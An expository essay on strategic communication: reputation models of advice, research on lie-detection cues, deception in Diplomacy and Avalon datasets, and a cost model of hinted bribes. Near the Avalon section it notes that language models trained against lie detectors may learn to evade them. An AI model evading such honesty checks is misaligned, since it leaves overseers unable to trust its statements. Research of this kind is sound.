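Suppose the customer needs a mouse today and a laptop next month. As before, half of all sellers are selfish, and A and B are equally likely to be the better product each time. The customer follows a recommendation only if it has at least a 60 per cent chance of being right, and otherwise goes to another shop. A selfish seller earns a commission of 1 on mouse A and 10 on laptop A. Before coming back for the laptop, the customer finds out whether the advice about the mouse was right.

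If mouse B is better, a selfish seller who recommends A earns 1 but reveals that he is selfish, and the customer buys the laptop elsewhere. If he recommends B, he earns nothing on the mouse, but a helpful seller would have said the same, so the customer still thinks he is equally likely to be selfish or helpful. When the seller then says "buy laptop A", the customer puts the chance that A is better at 2/3, as in the one-round case, and buys it. The seller earns 10 whether or not A is the better laptop.

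The customer may understand all this and still have no better option than to follow the advice. Good advice about the mouse is no evidence of goodwill here, because a selfish seller has just as much reason to give it. If the commission were 10 on the mouse and 1 on the laptop instead, a selfish seller would push mouse A regardless of which mouse was better for the customer, so an honest "buy B" would prove that the seller was helpful. Whether honest advice is evidence of goodwill therefore depends on what the seller stands to gain later.

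*A Theory of Credibility* (Joel Sobel, 1985) presents a general model of this kind. A receiver relies on a sender who may be a friend, with the same interests, or an enemy, with opposite ones. They interact for a fixed number of rounds, some more important than others, and after each round the receiver learns whether the sender told the truth. In the equilibrium Sobel studies, a friend is always truthful, so a single lie destroys the sender's credibility. An enemy may therefore tell the truth for a long time and lie only when the stakes are high enough to justify losing that credibility.

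Credibility can still grow in such a model, but only if some enemies give in to temptation early. Suppose the customer is more cautious and wants a 75 per cent chance of being right. If every selfish seller were honest about the mouse, "buy laptop A" would again be right with probability 2/3, so the customer would leave and the selfish seller would earn nothing from being honest. In equilibrium, selfish sellers recommend the better mouse B only half the time. Because they cheat the other half of the time, honest advice about the mouse raises the customer's estimate of the probability of goodwill from 1/2 to 2/3, which makes the laptop recommendation exactly 75 per cent likely to be right. The customer then follows it one time in ten, so a selfish seller expects to earn 1 whether or not he is honest about the mouse.

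### When a helpful adviser misreports

In Sobel's model, a friendly adviser has no reason to lie, and one wrong report is enough to expose an enemy. In practice, well-meaning advisers are sometimes wrong, so they also have to worry about their reputations.

Suppose helpful sellers correctly judge which mouse is better four times in five, selfish sellers always recommend A, and customers expect helpful sellers to say what they think. If a customer starts at even odds that the seller is helpful, hearing "buy A" lowers that probability to 44 per cent if A turns out to be better, and to 17 per cent if it doesn't. A customer who hears "buy B" will be certain that the seller is helpful, even if B turns out to be worse, because a selfish seller would never have said it.

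If a helpful seller thinks mouse A is better and says so, the customer will probably get the right mouse but will also doubt what the seller says about laptops next month. If the laptop matters much more, the seller helps the customer more by recommending the wrong mouse.

Stephen Morris analysed this incentive in *Political Correctness* in 2001. In his model, a good adviser wants what the decision-maker wants, but the decision-maker suspects that the adviser may be biased towards one option. For example, a social scientist who has come to doubt that affirmative action works may hesitate to tell a policymaker, for fear of seeming racist. Morris proved that if advisers care enough about their reputation, their advice conveys no information. As good advisers avoid the suspicious message, it becomes stronger evidence of bias, which gives other advisers more reason to avoid it. Biased advisers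 who want to be believed later avoid it too, until everyone says the same thing. Advisers need not be vain for this to happen, since in the repeated version of the model a good adviser cares about reputation only because it lets later advice have an effect.

In Sobel's model, an enemy tells the truth to seem like a friend, while in Morris's, a friend says something false to avoid being taken for an enemy. A listener who treats every false statement as a sign of ill will, or every statement against the speaker's apparent interest as a sign of honesty, will therefore misjudge the speaker in one of these cases.

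### Holding back the best argument

A speaker can also protect their reputation without saying anything false by choosing a weaker argument than the best one available. Barnett and colleagues call this the strong evidence effect. It is the counterpart of the weak evidence effect, in which listeners hold a weak argument against a speaker who would have shown a stronger one if they had it.

A biased seller can look more neutral than the average seller by choosing a slightly less persuasive fact. Suppose a seller has three true facts about a laptop, which would make a literal listener 60, 80 or 90 per cent confident in it. An unbiased seller picks one at random, while a seller with a bias $\beta$ of 10 picks the strongest about three times in four. If the customer thinks these two kinds of seller are equally common and assumes that both have such facts to choose from, the customer should put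 the probability of bias at 69 per cent after hearing the 90 per cent fact. After hearing the 80 per cent fact, the customer should put it at 41 per cent, which is below the 50 per cent they started with.

Barnett and colleagues represent this with a speaker who foresees the listener's joint inference about the facts and the bias, and who pays a cost for seeming biased:

$$C(u)=\mathbb{E}_{\beta\sim L_1(\cdot\mid u)}\big[|\beta|\big].$$

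The speaker's penalty for an utterance $u$ is the strength of bias that the pragmatic listener $L_1$ would expect after hearing it. When Barnett and colleagues added this third level of reasoning to their model of the Stick Contest, the model's score on one criterion improved from −16.4 to −18.3, with standard errors of about 9, and its score on another didn't change. They leave the effect itself as a conjecture. Some participants who expected contestants to hold back their longest stick explained it in these terms, and one wrote "show some variation to gain trust". But the judge already knew what each contestant wanted, so the contestants had less to hide than a seller with a secret commission.

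Perfors, Navarro and Shafto (2018), in *Stronger evidence isn't always better*, tested people who did have to worry about seeming biased. They asked 566 people to imagine being journalists who had interviewed 5, 10 or 15 people about climate change or a local candidate. All but one of the interviewees were 90 to 96 per cent confident in the claim, and the other was 4 per cent confident. Each participant could quote at most three interviewees.

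Three quotations average 63 per cent if they include the dissenter and 93 per cent if they don't. With five interviewees, the true average was 75 per cent, so including the dissenter made the article more accurate. With fifteen, the true average was 87 per cent, so leaving the dissenter out was much more accurate. Most participants still included the dissenter, and did so just as often with fifteen interviewees as with five. Progressives writing about climate change left the dissenter out more often.

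Another 571 people read such articles. They most often judged the journalist to be biased when the article contained no dissenter and impartial when it included one. Including a dissenter also lowered readers' confidence in the claim from 82.8 to 69.0 per cent, so journalists had to choose between seeming fair and leaving readers with an accurate impression.

Perfors and colleagues suggest that readers discounted unanimous evidence because it made the journalist look biased, which they call a "strong evidence effect". The discount can't have been large, since unanimous articles still persuaded people more than mixed ones. It is also uncertain whether the journalists were protecting their reputations. Perfors and colleagues point out that the journalists may have wanted to show the range of opinion, or may have given too much weight to a rare view. The instructions also reminded participants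 that they wanted to be a trusted news source, which may have encouraged them to look balanced.

### How many steps ahead people think

If customers learn that biased sellers avoid the strongest fact, they will suspect the 80 per cent fact too, and a seller who foresees this will choose differently again. Theories of strategic talk differ on where this reasoning ends.

In an equilibrium, each side's reasoning about the other has already ended, because each strategy is the best reply to the other. Level-k models instead give each player a fixed number of reasoning steps. A level-0 player follows some simple rule, a level-1 player makes the best reply to level 0, and so on. Iterated best response applies a version of this idea to language. *Signal to Act* (Franke, 2009) treats the conventional meaning of words as a focal point, an obvious place for both sides to begin.

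When interests coincide, the two approaches tend to agree. Once listeners take "some" to mean "not all" and speakers use it that way, neither gains by reasoning further. When interests conflict, the reasoning can cycle. In the coin game described earlier, Alice sees the result of a toss and wins if Bob guesses it wrong. If Alice expects Bob to take her words literally, she says "heads" when the coin shows tails. If Bob anticipates that, he guesses tails when she says "heads". If Alice expects him to do so, she tells the truth, and if Bob anticipates that, he believes her again.

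The cognitive hierarchy model, which Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong published in 2004, avoids the circle by having each player respond to a mixture of all the players who take fewer steps of reasoning. The number of steps follows a Poisson distribution. If its average is 1.5, then 22 per cent of players take no steps, 33 per cent take one and 25 per cent take two. Suppose an Alice who takes no steps tells the truth and a Bob who takes none believes her. Then every other Alice lies, because most of the Bobs who take fewer steps than she does would believe her. A Bob who takes one step still believes her, but every Bob who takes two or more steps guesses the opposite of what she says.

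| Assumption about the players | How often Alice's statement is false | How often Bob guesses right |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | independent of what Bob can infer | 50% |
| Literal Bob, Alice one step ahead | 100% | 0% |
| Same Alice, Bob one step ahead of her | 100% | 100% |
| Mixed depths, average 1.5 steps | 78% | 47% on average |

In equilibrium, Alice's words carry no information. But when people reason to different depths, Bob can guess right 78 per cent of the time by always assuming the opposite of what she says. Whether a liar's words are informative therefore depends on how deeply people actually reason.

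Oey, Schachner and Vul (2022), in *Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents*, cite 1.5 steps of reasoning as the average that best describes behaviour in earlier experiments. Many of these experiments used games designed to reveal depth of reasoning, such as guessing two thirds of the average number that everyone picks between 0 and 100. Someone who expects the others to pick at random, and so to average 50, says 33, and someone one step ahead says 22. The only equilibrium is 0. But Oey and colleagues warn that researchers usually tune the average depth to fit people's behaviour and don't check separately whether it describes the opponents people meet. A person who stops after one step may also be able to reason further but expect that nobody else will.

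### An experiment on lying and being caught

Oey and colleagues designed a game to study how liars and listeners adjust to each other. The two players see a box of red and blue marbles. The sender draws ten at random and reports how many are red, truthfully or not. The receiver, who can't see the draw, accepts the report or calls it a lie.

If the receiver accepts, the sender gets a point for every red marble reported and the receiver gets a point for every blue one. If the receiver catches a lie, the sender loses 5 points and the receiver gains 5. The receiver loses 5 points for a false accusation. A bigger lie therefore earns the sender more points if it succeeds but is harder to believe. In some conditions the sender earns points for blue marbles instead, and so has a reason to report too few red ones.

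In the first experiment, 212 students each played 100 rounds, alternating between the two roles. They thought they were playing another person, but their opponent was a computer. After the practice rounds they never learned whether a particular report was true or whether their opponent had believed them, so they had little chance to learn by trial and error. Red marbles made up 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the box, depending on the condition.

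Senders lied more often when their draw was worse for them. They also adjusted their lies to the contents of the box. The table gives the average false report by senders who drew five red marbles and earned points for red, along with the report that receivers were least likely to challenge.

| Red marbles in the box | Average false report after drawing five red | Report most readily accepted, sender paid for red | Report most readily accepted, sender paid for blue |
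|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.8 | 2.5 | 5.4 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 3.6 | 6.6 |
| 80% | 6.3 | 4.6 | 7.1 |

The contents of the box shouldn't have mattered if people lied by adding a comfortable amount to the truth, as theories based on a private aversion to lying suggest, or if senders thought that receivers made accusations at random. Receivers took account of the sender's motive. When the box was half red, the report they trusted most was three marbles lower if the sender wanted red than if the sender wanted blue.

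One result in the table resembles the behavior of Morris's adviser. When the box was mostly blue, senders who had drawn five red marbles gave false reports that averaged slightly below five, against their own interest. Some may have thought the truth sounded too good to be believed. This evidence is only suggestive, because the averages come from straight lines fitted to the data, and Oey and colleagues counted every false report as a lie, including accidental ones.

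In a second experiment, with 258 students, the receiver saw only the marbles behind a small window, while the sender saw both the window and the whole box. The window might show mostly red marbles when the box was mostly blue. Senders lied more often when the window made high numbers look plausible. The receiver's view also accounted for about 12 per cent of the variation in the size of the lies, compared with about 0.3 per cent for the true contents of the box.

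Oey and colleagues conclude that both sides reason to at least level 2, since receivers consider the sender's goals and senders consider the receiver's beliefs, but they can't say how much further people go. The evidence may not show this for senders, who can avoid implausible numbers just by knowing that receivers distrust unlikely events, without imagining receivers thinking about their motives. Participants also switched roles every round, which may have made them more strategic than people who only sell or only buy.

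Receivers in this game also had no private knowledge, because they knew only what the sender could see them looking at. Tan, Jara-Ettinger and Berke, in *Reasoning about knowledge in lie production*, propose that liars take into account what the listener might know privately. For example, a seller who plans to deny earning a commission has to consider whether the customer has a friend who used to work in the shop.

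### Feeding the listener a false motive

A speaker can exploit a listener who looks for motives by copying an honest speaker, or by letting the listener discover a motive that isn't the real one. Conradie and colleagues describe how the second method works in their model of biased narrators, where arrows connect each true state to the claims a speaker might make in that state.

The arrows help only if they actually constrain what the speaker says. If a king knows that readers will take "I conquered Egypt" to mean at least a border raid, he can claim the conquest without leaving home, and readers will still credit him with a raid. A reader who realises that the king has thought of this can no longer infer the facts from the claim without a further assumption about the king.

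To cover longer exchanges, Conradie and colleagues let the listener learn the speaker's aims one episode at a time. The listener records the speaker's claims, notes which ones can be checked, and infers what the speaker is trying to achieve. The speaker may then say something that contradicts those inferences and seems to damage the speaker's own cause. An ordinary listener assumes that the speaker had no choice, and so believes everything in that episode, including the claims that nobody can check. A strategic listener asks whether planting one of those uncheckable claims would have been worth the damage and, if so, believes the opposite of that claim.

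Their example is a story about a small textile trader in Amsterdam around 1950. His bank had always behaved as though it knew its business and he needed it more than it needed him. Then one of its directors, whom he had never met, invited him to a lavish lunch and asked his opinion of the city's economy. Over dessert the director mentioned that a firm that was one of the trader's important clients was doing very well. The trader didn't believe him, though an ordinary trader might have been flattered into it. He excused himself to wash his hands, ran to a telephone booth and told his office to stop all deliveries to the firm and reclaim what it had already delivered. Two weeks later the firm went bankrupt. The bank was its main creditor and had first claim on any stock in the firm's possession.

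Conradie and colleagues apply the same rule to Baruch Halpern's reading of the biblical story of King David. For most of the story, the narrator works hard to clear David of blame whenever a rival's death benefits him. Then the narrator reports that David slept with Bathsheba and had her husband Uriah killed, and even supplies a letter that ordinary people couldn't have known about. A reader who has come to expect excuses will probably accept this confession as the whole truth. Halpern suspects that the confession protects a claim that matters more to the narrator, that Bathsheba's later son Solomon was David's child and not Uriah's. On this reading, David was probably innocent of Uriah's murder, the only one the story admits he committed.

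The rule for strategic listeners is crude because it reverses every uncheckable claim in the surprising episode. It would also make a sincere confession impossible to believe whenever the speaker could gain from it. Conradie and colleagues accept that a better rule would treat uncheckable claims differently according to their relevance. The trader had better grounds than the rule, since he could see how much trouble the bank had taken and could find only one remark that might justify it. He also had little to lose by being wrong, apart from some delayed sales.

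### When motive and belief fit the same words

Even a speaker who isn't trying to mislead anyone about motives can leave the listener unable to identify them. What people say depends on both what they want and what they believe, and a change in one can cancel a change in the other:

| | Seller believes A is better | Seller believes B is better |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the customer to get the better product | "Buy A" | "Buy B" |
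| Wants the customer to get the worse product | "Buy B" | "Buy A" |

If B is better, a seller who says "buy A" may be well-meaning with a false belief or malicious with a true one. Both would say the same thing, so the listener has to rely on how common malice and error are. If 10 per cent of sellers are malicious and any seller's belief is wrong one time in five, the probability of malice after one piece of bad advice is 31 per cent.

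Further bad advice strengthens the evidence of malice only if an honest seller's errors would have been independent. After three wrong recommendations, the probability of malice is 88 per cent if an honest seller would have had to make three separate mistakes. The probability is still 31 per cent if a single false belief, such as that brand A is always superior, would explain all three.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, who work on how AI systems might learn what people want, gave this problem a general form in a 2018 paper, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person's behaviour by a policy $\pi$, which specifies what the person would do in every possible situation. A reward function $R$ represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$ represents how the person turns wants into actions, including any false beliefs and errors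 of reasoning. An explanation of the behaviour is any pair that produces it:

$$p(R)=\pi.$$

If any planner is allowed, then for every possible reward function there is a planner that produces the person's policy $\pi$. The easiest to find is one that produces $\pi$ whatever the person wants. So even knowing exactly how someone would behave in all circumstances does not narrow down what they might want.

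Armstrong and Mindermann proved that preferring the simplest explanation isn't enough to solve this problem. Some absurd explanations are almost as simple as an explanation can be. One is that the person is perfectly rational and wants only to behave as $\pi$ prescribes. Another is that the person wants the reverse and is perfectly bad at getting it. Each needs little more than a description of the behaviour. A realistic account, which separates the person's wants from their biases, contains more information and is likely to be more complex.

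The models of persuasive speakers, in which the probability of an utterance is proportional to $\exp(\alpha U)$, have the same ambiguity. Reversing the sign of both the speaker's utility $U$ and the rationality parameter $\alpha$ leaves every probability unchanged. Inferring motives with these models requires assuming that $\alpha$ is positive, meaning that speakers tend to say what serves their aims. This is reasonable for people, but their words alone can't establish it. Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to an observer who knows only behaviour and accepts any account of how wants lead to actions. Listeners usually know more than that about other people, so the result doesn't make it impossible to infer motives.

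With such an assumption, a listener can look for evidence that separates belief from motive. The customer might show the seller a test report that favours B. An honest but mistaken seller should then change the recommendation, while a malicious one already knew that B was better. If the recommendation switches from A to B when the commission does, a false belief about the products is unlikely to be the reason. The customer might also learn what the seller believed from something the seller did without expecting customers to see it, such as messaging a colleague or choosing a laptop for personal use.

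A speaker can learn to expect each of these tests. A malicious seller who expects the test report can pretend to be persuaded by it, although the customer then gets the right laptop. A seller who knows that customers notice which laptop he uses can bring an A to work, but he then has to use the worse machine, which is a bigger sacrifice than saying "buy A".

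## How well verbal cues betray deception in practice

A customer could listen for signs of lying in how a seller talks, instead of working out what the seller would choose to say. A seller who is lying about a commission might give fewer details than an honest one, hesitate more or be oddly friendly. Features like these are called cues if they are more or less common in deceptive speakers than in honest ones.

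### What a weak cue is worth

Bayes' rule expresses the value of a cue as a likelihood ratio, which compares how often it occurs in lies and in truths:

$$\frac{P(\text{lie}\mid\text{cue})}{P(\text{truth}\mid\text{cue})}=\frac{P(\text{cue}\mid\text{lie})}{P(\text{cue}\mid\text{truth})}\times\frac{P(\text{lie})}{P(\text{truth})}.$$

Suppose sellers use the word "honestly" in 30 per cent of false claims and 25 per cent of true ones. The word is then 1.2 times as likely to appear in a false claim as in a true one. A customer who initially thinks a lie is as likely as not should raise that probability from 50 to 55 per cent after hearing the word. If only one claim in twenty is false, the probability rises from 5 to 6 per cent.

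Several weak cues can together provide strong evidence, because the ratios of independent cues multiply. Ten independent cues with a ratio of 1.2 each have a combined ratio of 6.2. But few liars show all ten. With these figures, a typical liar shows three, and the seven missing cues count slightly in his favour. A customer who started at even odds would then put the chance that the seller is lying at only 52 per cent. Real cues also overlap. A nervous seller may hesitate, repeat himself and speak in a higher voice, and a customer who treats these as three independent cues counts the nervousness three times.

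| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a lie, starting from 50% | Starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weak cue | 1.2 | 55% | 6% |
| Ten independent weak cues, all present | 6.2 | 86% | 25% |
| A contradiction found in 40% of lies and 2% of truths | 20 | 95% | 51% |

### Lie detection in the laboratory

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined the results of 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged, without special training or equipment, whether others were lying. On average they were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They recognised 47 per cent of lies and 61 per cent of truths. A listener's judgement that someone is lying is therefore weak evidence of a lie, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.2.

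Experience doesn't seem to help people detect lies. Aamodt and Custer (2006), in *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?*, combined 108 studies with 16,537 participants and found that police officers, detectives, judges and psychologists did no better than other people. There is also little evidence that a few people have a natural talent for it. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, a later analysis by Bond and DePaulo found that the best individual scores, about 75 per cent, were no higher than the best scores that guessing would have produced.

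*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) points out that listeners might fail to detect lies because they rely on the wrong cues or because there are few good ones. Listeners do have some doubtful habits, such as strongly associating lying with an impression of incompetence, but the cues themselves are also weak. The table shows results from a 2003 meta-analysis by DePaulo and colleagues, as reported in Levine's *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research* (2018). The effect size is the difference between the averages for lies and truths, in standard deviations. The last column converts the effect size into the accuracy of the best single cut-off, assuming that the cue follows a bell curve with the same spread in lies and truths.

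| Cue | Number of studies | Effect size | Accuracy from this cue alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer details | 24 | 0.30 | 56% |
| Sounding uncertain | 10 | 0.30 | 56% |
| Higher vocal pitch | 21 | 0.21 | 54% |
| Fewer references to oneself | 12 | 0.03 | 51% |
| Shorter answers | 49 | 0.03 | 51% |
| Pauses filled with "um" and the like | 16 | 0.00 | 50% |

Combining cues appears to detect lies much better than relying on a single cue. *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues* (Hartwig and Bond, 2014) covers 144 samples, with 26,866 messages from 9,380 people, in which researchers had predicted lying from two or more cues at once. The predictions were right nearly 70 per cent of the time. Reaching that accuracy would take about twenty independent cues if each were as weak as vocal pitch.

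Levine argues that this figure mostly reflects overfitting, in which a formula captures chance patterns in the data used to build it. If researchers fit a formula with ten cues to 100 interviews, and none of the cues had anything to do with lying, the formula would still classify about 63 per cent of those interviews correctly on average, but it would do no better than chance on new ones. In a typical study, most of the predictive power came from a single cue, but no cue has been consistently strong across studies. Overfitting should raise accuracy more when researchers use more cues, but the number of cues made no difference, so overfitting may not be the whole explanation.

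A cue that signals lying in one group of speakers may be unrelated to lying, or even signal honesty, in another. In an experiment that Levine and colleagues published in 2005, people who had learned four research-based cues did worse at detecting lies than people with no training. When the experimenters coded the recordings for these cues, three of the four were related to lying in the opposite direction from earlier findings. The recordings came from only two speakers, and the differences between them were much larger than the differences between their lies and their truths.

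Laboratory studies also leave out much of the information a customer could use. In a typical study, 41 people each judged 16 messages, each from a different stranger and typically 52 seconds long. Experimenters usually tell participants when to lie, so judges can't learn from the lies what a person stands to gain. The judge usually can't ask questions, check facts or wait to see what the speaker does next.

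Evidence is mixed on whether such lies are too trivial to produce visible signs, as critics often say. In experiments that varied speakers' motivation to be believed, Bond and DePaulo found that lies by motivated speakers were slightly easier to detect, but comparisons between studies showed no such advantage. Hartwig and Bond likewise found that neither motivation nor strong emotion made lies more predictable. Motivated speakers seemed less honest whether or not they were lying, so an honest seller who badly needs the sale may arouse suspicion.

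Hearing or reading a speaker's words helps people detect deception more than seeing the speaker does. People who watched silent video were right about 50.5 per cent of the time when judging whether someone was lying, compared with 53 per cent for those who had only sound and 54 per cent for those who had both. In direct comparisons, people who read transcripts also did better than those who watched silent video, and not significantly worse than those who had both sound and video.

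### Truth-default theory

Levine's truth-default theory, published in 2014, starts from the idea that people normally believe what they hear without considering whether it is true. They become suspicious when prompted by something like an obvious motive to deceive or a conflict with what they already know. This default works well as long as most speakers are honest. If one statement in twenty is a lie, someone who believes everything is right 95 per cent of the time, while someone with the hit rates that Bond and DePaulo found would be right only about 60 per cent. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines Bond and DePaulo's data from this perspective, including the implications of studies in which exactly half the messages are lies.

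On this theory, honest and dishonest speakers have the same kinds of goals. An honest seller and a lying one both want to make a sale, and the liar lies because the truth gets in the way. Lying therefore need not produce a distinctive state of mind that shows in behaviour, as cue-based theories assume it does. Levine advises attending to what the speaker says and to the situation. The customer can ask whether the truth would be a problem for this seller, and look for claims that a price list or another customer could contradict.

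Levine's best evidence is a 2014 field experiment by Thomas Ormerod and Coral Dando at international airports. Security agents spent two weeks learning either to spot suspicious behaviour or to question passengers about the content of their accounts. Agents using the first method caught 3 per cent of the mock passengers the researchers sent through screening, while those using the second caught about two-thirds. The value of either method also depends on how many honest passengers it flags. The experiment tested a whole method of questioning, so it doesn't show how much a listener gains from considering motives alone.

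Training people to detect lies has had less success. In one meta-analysis, training raised accuracy on lies from 49 to 55 per cent but lowered accuracy on truths from 58 to 56. Levine concludes that training mainly makes people more cynical. Training in verbal content worked better than training in nonverbal cues.

A motive to lie doesn't distinguish liars from honest speakers if both have it. When nearly every seller earns a commission, a customer who learns that this seller earns one has reason to be careful but still can't tell which claims are false. A claim that contradicts a checkable fact can be far stronger evidence of lying, because honest sellers rarely make such claims.

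### Betrayal in Diplomacy

Strategic games let researchers study lies that people tell for their own reasons, along with a record of what happened next. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power before the First World War. They negotiate, mostly in private, then submit written orders that take effect simultaneously. The game has no dice, and players usually need allies to make progress, but a shared win is less prestigious than a solo victory.

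*Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (Niculae, Kumar and colleagues, 2015) studied 249 online games containing 145,000 messages. The researchers looked for pairs of players who had repeatedly supported each other's armies until one attacked the other. In one case, Austria answered an ally's proposal with "Sounds like a perfect plan! Happy to follow through" and then invaded. The researchers matched each betrayal with a lasting friendship of similar length that began at a similar stage of a game, and analysed only messages from before the last friendly act.

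Niculae and colleagues used software to measure positive and negative sentiment, politeness, requests, how much players wrote, and words that mark arguments or plans, such as "because" and "next". Eventual betrayers expressed more positive sentiment than players in lasting friendships, and used fewer planning words than their victims. A classifier that combined such features correctly classified 57 per cent of game seasons as part of a doomed or a lasting friendship, compared with 52 per cent expected by chance. The researchers tested it on games that weren't used to train it, so this small gain is better evidence than a formula's fit to the data used to build it.

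The researchers also say that the classifier outperformed the human players, but this comparison is unfair to the players. It counted a case as a betrayal only if the victim had kept cooperating, so it left out intended victims who saw the attack coming and struck first. A message can also be sincere if the player decides to attack only after writing it.

Politeness is an unstable cue. Over the whole friendship, future betrayers were slightly more polite than their victims, but as the attack approached, the betrayers became less polite and the victims became more polite. A player who had learned to distrust polite allies would therefore become less suspicious just before the betrayal.

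In 2020 Denis Peskov and colleagues released a set of Diplomacy games in which senders marked whether each message was a lie and receivers marked whether they believed it. *PU-Lie* (2025), a study that used the data to train lie detectors, reports that the set contains 17,289 messages from 12 games and that about 4.5 per cent are lies. Peskov and colleagues reported that their best model, which used the preceding conversation and the balance of power between the players, predicted lies nearly as well as the players did.

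Because under 5 per cent of messages are lies, a detector that calls every message true is more than 95 per cent accurate. For a cue to make a message more likely to be a lie than the truth, it would have to be about 21 times as common in lies as in truths. *Should I Trust You?* (2025), which presents a detector for deceptive proposals, reports that lies about moves on the board are rarer still, at under 1.7 per cent of messages.

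Players in later games also had trouble deciding whom to distrust. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) analysed 24 games between people and Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy-playing AI system. The human players thought that 14.4 per cent of Cicero's messages to them were lies, yet humans broke their commitments more often than Cicero did. A broken commitment isn't always a lie, since plans can change, but the players may have judged Cicero more by what they thought it was than by what it did. Attention to context, which truth-default theory recommends, can also mislead a listener.

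### Hidden roles in Avalon

In the game Avalon, each player secretly belongs to a Good majority or an Evil minority. The players send small teams on quests, which any Evil player on the team can sabotage anonymously, and then argue about who was responsible. *AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects 5,000 utterances from 250 games of a simplified version with three Good and two Evil players. One Good player, the Investigator, tries to identify the two Evil players.

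AVCORP classifies what the other four players say into 37 tactics along two dimensions, the utterance's relation to the truth and its social goal. An utterance may be openly factual, slanted, careless about the facts or knowingly false, and its goal may be to cooperate, defend oneself, exploit a situation or harm someone. "Truthful misdirection", for example, uses accurate details to distract from what matters, while "hard lying" asserts the opposite of what the speaker knows. The scheme therefore covers speakers who deceive without saying anything false, whom a detector of false statements would miss.

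The collection also records the Investigator's reasoning after each quest. For every other player, the Investigator considers how the evidence would look if that player were Good and if they were Evil, sets a level of suspicion, and describes what the player believes. For strong suspects, the Investigator also works out what they want others to believe. In one game, a two-player quest fails and one of the two deflects the other's accusation. The Investigator infers that the one who deflected hopes the uncertainty will delay a verdict.

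The recorded reasoning identifies the correct pair by the end of 93 per cent of games, against 17 per cent for a random guess. The quest results alone identify the pair in only 12 of the 250 games, so Saad and colleagues credit most of the success to the dialogue. The 93 per cent is probably somewhat inflated. Language models wrote two versions of the reasoning for each round, and when both met every quality criterion, the judging model favoured the one closer to the true answer. Team choices and votes may also have revealed some roles, because the software generated them partly from the players' roles.

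Language models also wrote nearly all the dialogue, to fit tactics that the software or another model had already assigned. The collection therefore shows how language models portray Evil players, which may differ from how people behave when hiding something.

Saad and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, to produce this kind of reasoning and tested it on 25 games that weren't in its training data. The best version also learned to label tactics.

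| Model | Games in which it named exactly the Evil pair |
|---|---|
| Best trained detector | 18 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 of 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 of 25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 of 25 |
| Qwen3-8B without training, same prompt | 12 of 25 |

A small model can thus learn to match a much larger one on games like those it trained on. The exact ranking is less reliable, because a difference of two games out of 25 could easily be luck and the researchers trained the best version only once. A version that didn't learn to label tactics averaged 16 games over three training runs, so the labels may have helped a little.

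### New settings and speakers who adapt

The same detectors did much worse on 20 games between human players. These games also had different rules, with six players and additional special roles. The best detector named exactly the right pair in 7 games. Without training, Qwen3-8B did so in 4 games with the same prompt and in 8 with a prompt that didn't ask for tactics.

Saad and colleagues also scored the accusations in each round with F1, a measure between 0 and 1 that rewards both finding the Evil players and not accusing anyone else. Training raised scores from 0.43–0.46 to 0.53–0.60, but a detector that accused all five candidates in every round would have scored 0.57. Much of the gain came from accusing more players, much as courses in lie detection mainly made people more suspicious. Without training, Qwen3-8B named 1.2 to 1.6 players per round, depending on the prompt, while the trained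 detectors named 2.1 to 3.1. With the prompt that left out tactics, a smaller share of the trained detectors' accusations were correct.

The move from artificial to human Avalon is also fairly small, and Saad and colleagues haven't tested their detectors outside the game. *UNIDECOR* (2023) put the Diplomacy messages and several other collections of honest and deceptive language into a common format, so that researchers could train a detector on one collection and test it on another. It found that detectors generalised poorly.

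Even a cue that carries over to a new setting may stop working once liars imitate honest speakers, as the seller does by recommending B to pass the customer's test. The same can happen when developers use a lie detector to train a language model. The title of *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) indicates that the model may become more honest or may learn to evade the detector.

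Verbal cues are easy to fake. A Diplomacy player who has read Niculae and colleagues' findings and intends to betray an ally can add plans for next year to every message. Moving an army away from the ally's border is a harder way to fake loyalty, because it delays the attack.

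## Hints, insinuation and deniability

A Diplomacy player planning a betrayal wants nobody to notice, but other speakers with something to hide need at least some listeners to notice it. A driver who hopes to bribe his way out of a speeding ticket can succeed only if the officer realises that he is offering money, but an honest officer who realises it may arrest him. Because the driver can't tell whether the officer is honest, he needs words that a corrupt officer will act on and an honest one can't use against him, such as "Is there some way to take care of it here?"

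Linguists had mostly explained such indirect requests as politeness, and so as a form of cooperation. Pinker, Nowak and Lee (2008), in *The logic of indirect speech*, object that the driver isn't cooperating with an honest officer, because the officer wants to enforce the law and the driver is trying to prevent that.

### What a bribe costs

In their model, a share $q$ of officers are honest. A bribe costs the driver $c_0$, a ticket costs more, $c_1$, and an arrest for bribery costs more still, $c_2$. When the driver makes a remark, a corrupt officer takes it as an offer and accepts with probability $L_c$, and an honest one takes it as an offer and arrests him with probability $L_h$. If neither happens, he gets the ticket. His expected cost is

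$$y=q\,\big[c_2L_h+c_1(1-L_h)\big]+(1-q)\,\big[c_0L_c+c_1(1-L_c)\big].$$

Suppose a ticket costs 200, a bribe 50 and an arrest 1,000, and let $q$ be the probability that the officer is honest. Saying nothing always costs 200. Every corrupt officer accepts an open offer and every honest one makes an arrest, so an open offer costs $1000q+50(1-q)$ on average. This is less than 200 only if $q$ is below 150/950, that is, if more than about 84 per cent of officers are corrupt. A perfect hint, which every corrupt officer accepts and no honest one can act on, costs $200q+50(1-q)$ on average. This is less than 200 if any officers are corrupt.

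| Share of corrupt officers | Say nothing | Open offer | Perfect hint | Imperfect hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 905 | 185 | 260 |
| 50% | 200 | 525 | 125 | 180 |
| 90% | 200 | 145 | 65 | 100 |
| 100% | 200 | 50 | 50 | 80 |

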